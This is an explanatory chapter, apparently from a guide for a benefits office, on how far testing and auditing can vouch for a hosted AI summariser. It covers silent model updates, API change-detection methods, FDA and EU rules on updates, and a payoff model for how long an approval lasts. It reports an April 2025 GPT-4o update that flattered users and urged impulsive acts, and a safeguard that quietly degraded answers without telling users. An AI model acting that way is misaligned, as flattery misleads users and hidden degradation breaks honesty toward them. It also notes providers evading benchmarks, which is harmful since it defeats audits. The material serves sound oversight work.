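If the office checks 300 files and finds no bad summaries, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. In a county with 10,000 files a year, that would allow up to 100 bad summaries a year. A single failure in the check would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to one in 10,000, the office would need 30,000 clean results. If checking a summary against the full file takes an hour, that would take one caseworker about 15 years.

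The rule also assumes that the test files are a random sample of the files the assistant will process. If only 15 of the 300 contain letters in Vietnamese, clean results on all 15 are compatible with a failure rate of 18% on such letters, so the office should deliberately test more of them and calculate a separate limit for them. The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they miss a third of the omissions, 300 clean results only support a limit of 1.5%. Finally, it assumes that the system stays the same and processes test files the same way as any others.

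Random testing is an especially poor way to find a fault that appears only under particular conditions. A tester who knows the conditions can test under them directly, and a few dozen tests may be enough. But someone has to disclose those conditions to the tester first.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer three kinds of request instead: those about hacking, those about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in its place.

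The 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard, which the post did not mention. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, preserved the original wording. Anthropic would limit how well Fable 5 helped with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. It would do this by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic would not tell the user or send the request to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

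If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, the 3/n rule means that a tester would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Those requests would have to come from the whole of Anthropic's traffic, which only Anthropic can sample. A benefits office could send a million files without triggering the safeguard, and it would be right to conclude that nothing was wrong for its own purposes. A company that trains language models could send 50 relevant requests in an afternoon and not know that the safeguard had affected all of them.

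An affected answer is also much harder to recognise than to encounter, because it would be only somewhat worse than it might have been, and every model sometimes gives poor answers. If the safeguard cut the model's success rate on some set of tasks from 80% to 60%, a tester would need to run about 80 tasks on the altered model and 80 on an unaltered one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most customers had no unaltered version to test.

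Critics learned of the safeguard by reading about it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best model in the world for his own work. He said Anthropic was mixing reasonable safety policies with quiet protection of its market position, and asked why it did not send the affected requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests. Fortune (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who thought the policy helped those who say that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

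Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic now visibly sends requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, or, if they come through the API, refuses them and gives a reason.

The company had reasons to restrict this kind of help. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it worried about speeding up developers whose models would be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It also told Fortune that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

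Anthropic hid the restriction for a more practical reason. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be broad and robust, which takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrow, so it catches fewer innocent requests. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false alarms for a while.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning for the answers themselves, and thinks the hidden version was the kindest to users by that measure. But he argues it was still unacceptable, because many more people would start to wonder whether a strange answer was sabotage. He would prefer a visible downgrade, even in ten times as many cases. That seems right for a product people rely on at work. The secrecy that stopped attackers from learning by trial and error would have stopped honest customers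 too, and they had no other way to check whether an answer had been sabotaged.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard before anyone caught it, and a company that wanted to deceive its customers would have left it out. The episode is therefore better evidence about the limits of testing than about Anthropic's honesty. If the card had left out the passage, outsiders might have suspected something but would have struggled to prove it. Anthropic's revised card notes the change and briefly describes the first version, but it omits the 0.03% estimate, which readers now have to find in copies that other people made.

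The visible safeguards may matter more to the benefits office than the hidden one. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests related to biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and claimants' files often contain medical letters. If some of these letters set off the filter, the API would notify the vendor's software. The vendor would decide what to do next, and could send the file to a different model without telling the caseworker. The office should ask the vendor to mark every summary from a model other than the one the office tested.

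## Whether an approval survives a model update

A test or an audit is evidence only about the system as it was at the time. A hosted model runs on another company's computers, and that company can change it overnight. The benefits office therefore couldn't be sure it was still using the model it had tested, even if every summary carried the name of the model that wrote it.

### How a model changes while its name stays the same

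The most obvious change is new weights. OpenAI (2025) reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of launching it in ChatGPT, all under the same name.

A company can also rewrite the model's standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X got a model with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

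A host can also compress a model by rounding its weights, which lets it run on cheaper machines. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that this preserves most of the model's abilities and changes its answers only slightly, so the compression is hard to detect. Identical weights can produce different answers when run on different chips or software.

Finally, a company can route requests to another model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model, whose name included a version number, to a different, larger model. It announced this in a public changelog, but a customer who hadn't read it could have kept using the old name.

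The risk is greater when a vendor buys access from an unofficial reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model endpoints (addresses for sending requests to a particular model) from three such resellers. Eleven failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A benefits office should ask its vendor which model the vendor uses and whose account it uses to access the model.

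### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

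Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable results and launched it anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

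Measuring whether users like a model's answers is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI had made the same mistake in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change prominently.

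Five days is fast, but hundreds of millions of people were reading the answers. A benefits office has only a few dozen caseworkers, and if an update makes the summaries shorter and more confident, they may like the change and not report it as a problem.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models got worse, although nobody had meant to change them. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% at the peak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the other two faults put odd characters or broken code into some answers and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

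Users complained before Anthropic understood the problem. Its own tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the faults affected each differently, so the complaints didn't fit a single pattern. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had mitigated all three faults by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

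The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. If the benefits office had run all its test files in one session, it might have seen a cluster of faults or none. The 3/n rule for clean tests assumes that each file is an independent draw, so applying it after a clean session would have made the office too confident.

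Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A customer can believe this completely and still be exposed to faults, because the promise covers only what Anthropic intends.

A similar case followed in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes.

| Change | In force | Effect on users |
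|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Faulty attempt to clear old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic told users about the first change inside the product. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal feedback, and neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The faulty change that cleared old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction to write less passed weeks of testing, and Anthropic found its effect only after running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Fortune reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt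 "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

This case is the closest to the benefits office's position, because the office's assistant is also a product built around a model. None of the three changes affected the API, so a developer who checked the underlying model there would have found nothing wrong. One line of the new instruction limited Claude's final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. A vendor might add a similar line to a summarising tool to save money, and the summaries could then leave out an appeal deadline.

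### Rerunning the same tests

The office can keep a fixed set of closed files and have the assistant summarise them again every month. If an update breaks 3% of summaries, a random set of 100 files has a 95% chance of including at least one affected file. However, language models often give different answers to the same request, so the office should first run the set several times on the approved version to see how much the summaries normally vary.

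In a well-known 2023 study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March version to 51% in its June version. This showed that a newer version can be much worse at a particular task. It wasn't evidence of a silent update, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, because the two were openly presented as different versions.

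Fixed tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to check for, which is how OpenAI missed sycophancy. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the proper model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. This would be easy with a public benchmark and harder with a county's own files, if the county adds some new ones each time.

### Statistical tests for a changed model

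Other tests look for any difference between two sets of outputs, without judging which is better. In model equality testing, an auditor sends the same prompts to both systems and calculates

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the first system, y and y′ are answers from the second, E means the average, and k counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If both systems run the same model, answers should agree across the two sets about as often as within each set, and the result will be close to zero. The auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the result each time to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

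The method works poorly on subtle changes. When Cai and colleagues used it to detect compression in smaller models, its power (the chance of detecting a real change) stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but these were right only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. A change this hard to detect may not matter for most uses, but it could still affect some groups of claimants more than others.

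*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test for a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own machine and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the surprise of all the answers together, so the auditor first adjusts for this. The auditor then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares the count with what honest settings would produce.

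When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, with a median of 99%. Two earlier tests, including a version of model equality testing, detected nothing under the same conditions. On each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the new test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. Each audit took a few minutes of computing and cost less than $0.16 in fees.

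But the test does worst when the substitute is the previous release of the same model, which is the case most like a silent update. In one such setting, it never detected the substitution more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used for Claude or GPT. And in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it flagged an endpoint that openly added its own standing instructions. Almost every vendor adds instructions of its own, so the office could get an alarm even if the right model was running.

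A customer who only wants to know whether something has changed can use a cheaper method that doesn't need the weights. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to each endpoint every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. In laboratory tests, this could detect a change as small as training the model on one extra example, and it would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. They tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

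Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return these probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) they developed a version that needs only text. They look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. At its minimum randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, but a tiny change to its weights can make it give the same word every time. They found such prompts on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes, one of which was Together AI's redirect.

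These two methods can suggest that a model has changed, but they can't show what changed or whether it matters. One suspected change was probably just a superficial difference in how the provider split text into tokens. The methods also can't detect anything present from the start, such as the safeguard that Anthropic hid in Fable 5 at launch. The office probably can't run them through a finished product, but its vendor could. The contract could require the vendor to run one every day and report any suspected change, and the office would then rerun its own test files.

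### Approving updates in advance

Drug companies need the FDA's permission before they make major manufacturing changes. Requiring a new application for every significant update to medical AI would make patients wait longer for improvements, so the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out its current advice on these plans.

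In the first part, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the performance the device must achieve after each one. The FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of changes (FDA Law Blog, 2025). It also wants to know when the manufacturer will introduce them, whether they will be automatic, and how many of the devices already in use will get them. The second part is a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance. In the third, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks.

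Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan can still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan, to Fibresolve, a product that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used to retrain it. The developers also had to check that it did no worse than the original in particular groups of patients.

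Most manufacturers don't yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. In 2025, an FDA official said companies still sometimes propose plans for changes that wouldn't need a new application anyway, according to RAPS. These figures don't show how many updates manufacturers have made under the plans or whether any bad updates got through.

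The benefits office could borrow the idea by having its vendor list the changes it expects, such as a new model version or revised instructions, and release each one only after it passes the office's tests. Any other change would need a new approval. But the plan can't list changes that the developer makes without telling the vendor, and the tests can miss problems. OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably have passed, because it did well on the tests that OpenAI ran. The office should therefore also let a few caseworkers try each new version before everyone gets it.

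### Fixed versions and the European rule

The office could instead ask for a model that won't be updated. Many developers offer fixed versions, often with a date in the name, and promise not to change them. The evidence that they keep this promise is fairly encouraging. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in a dated version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. But Together AI's redirect shows that a version number doesn't guarantee that a customer will keep getting the same model, and a fixed version doesn't protect against faulty servers or changes to the product around the model.

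Providers also retire fixed versions. At an hour per summary, testing a replacement on 300 files would take one caseworker about eight weeks, nearly all of the 61 days' notice that Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the office had only the 30 days of overlap in the GSA clause, it would need two caseworkers. Still, a change on a known date is much easier to manage than an unannounced one. If the office ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could choose when to switch, but it would go without improvements until then.

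Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's plan.

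The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

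The rule's weakness is that the provider usually judges whether a change affects compliance. In all three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's tests at first suggested that nothing was wrong. A provider in that position would probably conclude in good faith that it didn't need a new assessment.

### How long the office's approval should last

Suppose the assistant has passed its pilot, and the bad case is now an update that makes the summaries harmful without anyone noticing. If the chance of this in a given year is r, the earlier formulas still apply. Full use is worth 100 − 400r thousand dollars that year and limited use is worth 40 − 80r thousand, so limited use is better once r exceeds 0.1875.

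Nobody has measured r, but the monitoring studies provide a little evidence. Chauvin and colleagues' 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, r would reach 0.1875 if about one change in four was harmful and went unnoticed. That seems high for a typical provider, but most of their endpoints served open-weight models, and the rate of suspected changes ranged from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks.

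An unnoticed fault can also last into later years. The next table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, assuming that each year has a 10% chance of a harmful update and that the harm continues because nobody retests the system.

| Year after the pilot | Chance that the system is harmful | Full use | Limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60 | 32 |
| 2 | 19% | 24 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 27.1% | −8.4 | 18.3 |

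If the annual chance is 10%, full use is clearly better in the first year but slightly worse by the second, so an approval without retesting should last about a year. If the chance is 5%, full use remains better for four years.

Regular testing can make full use worthwhile even when updates are riskier. With a 25% chance of a harmful update and no tests, full use is worth nothing in the first year and limited use is worth $20,000. Suppose monthly tests would catch four out of five harmful updates early enough for the office to switch off the assistant and avoid any loss. Full use would then be worth 0.75 × $100,000 − 0.05 × $300,000 = $60,000. That is $40,000 more than limited use, so the office should be willing to pay up to $40,000 a year for the tests. Checking 100 summaries by hand every month would take 1,200 hours a year, which could easily cost more. But the office already knows which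 deadlines and diagnoses belong in each test summary, so software could do most of the checking.
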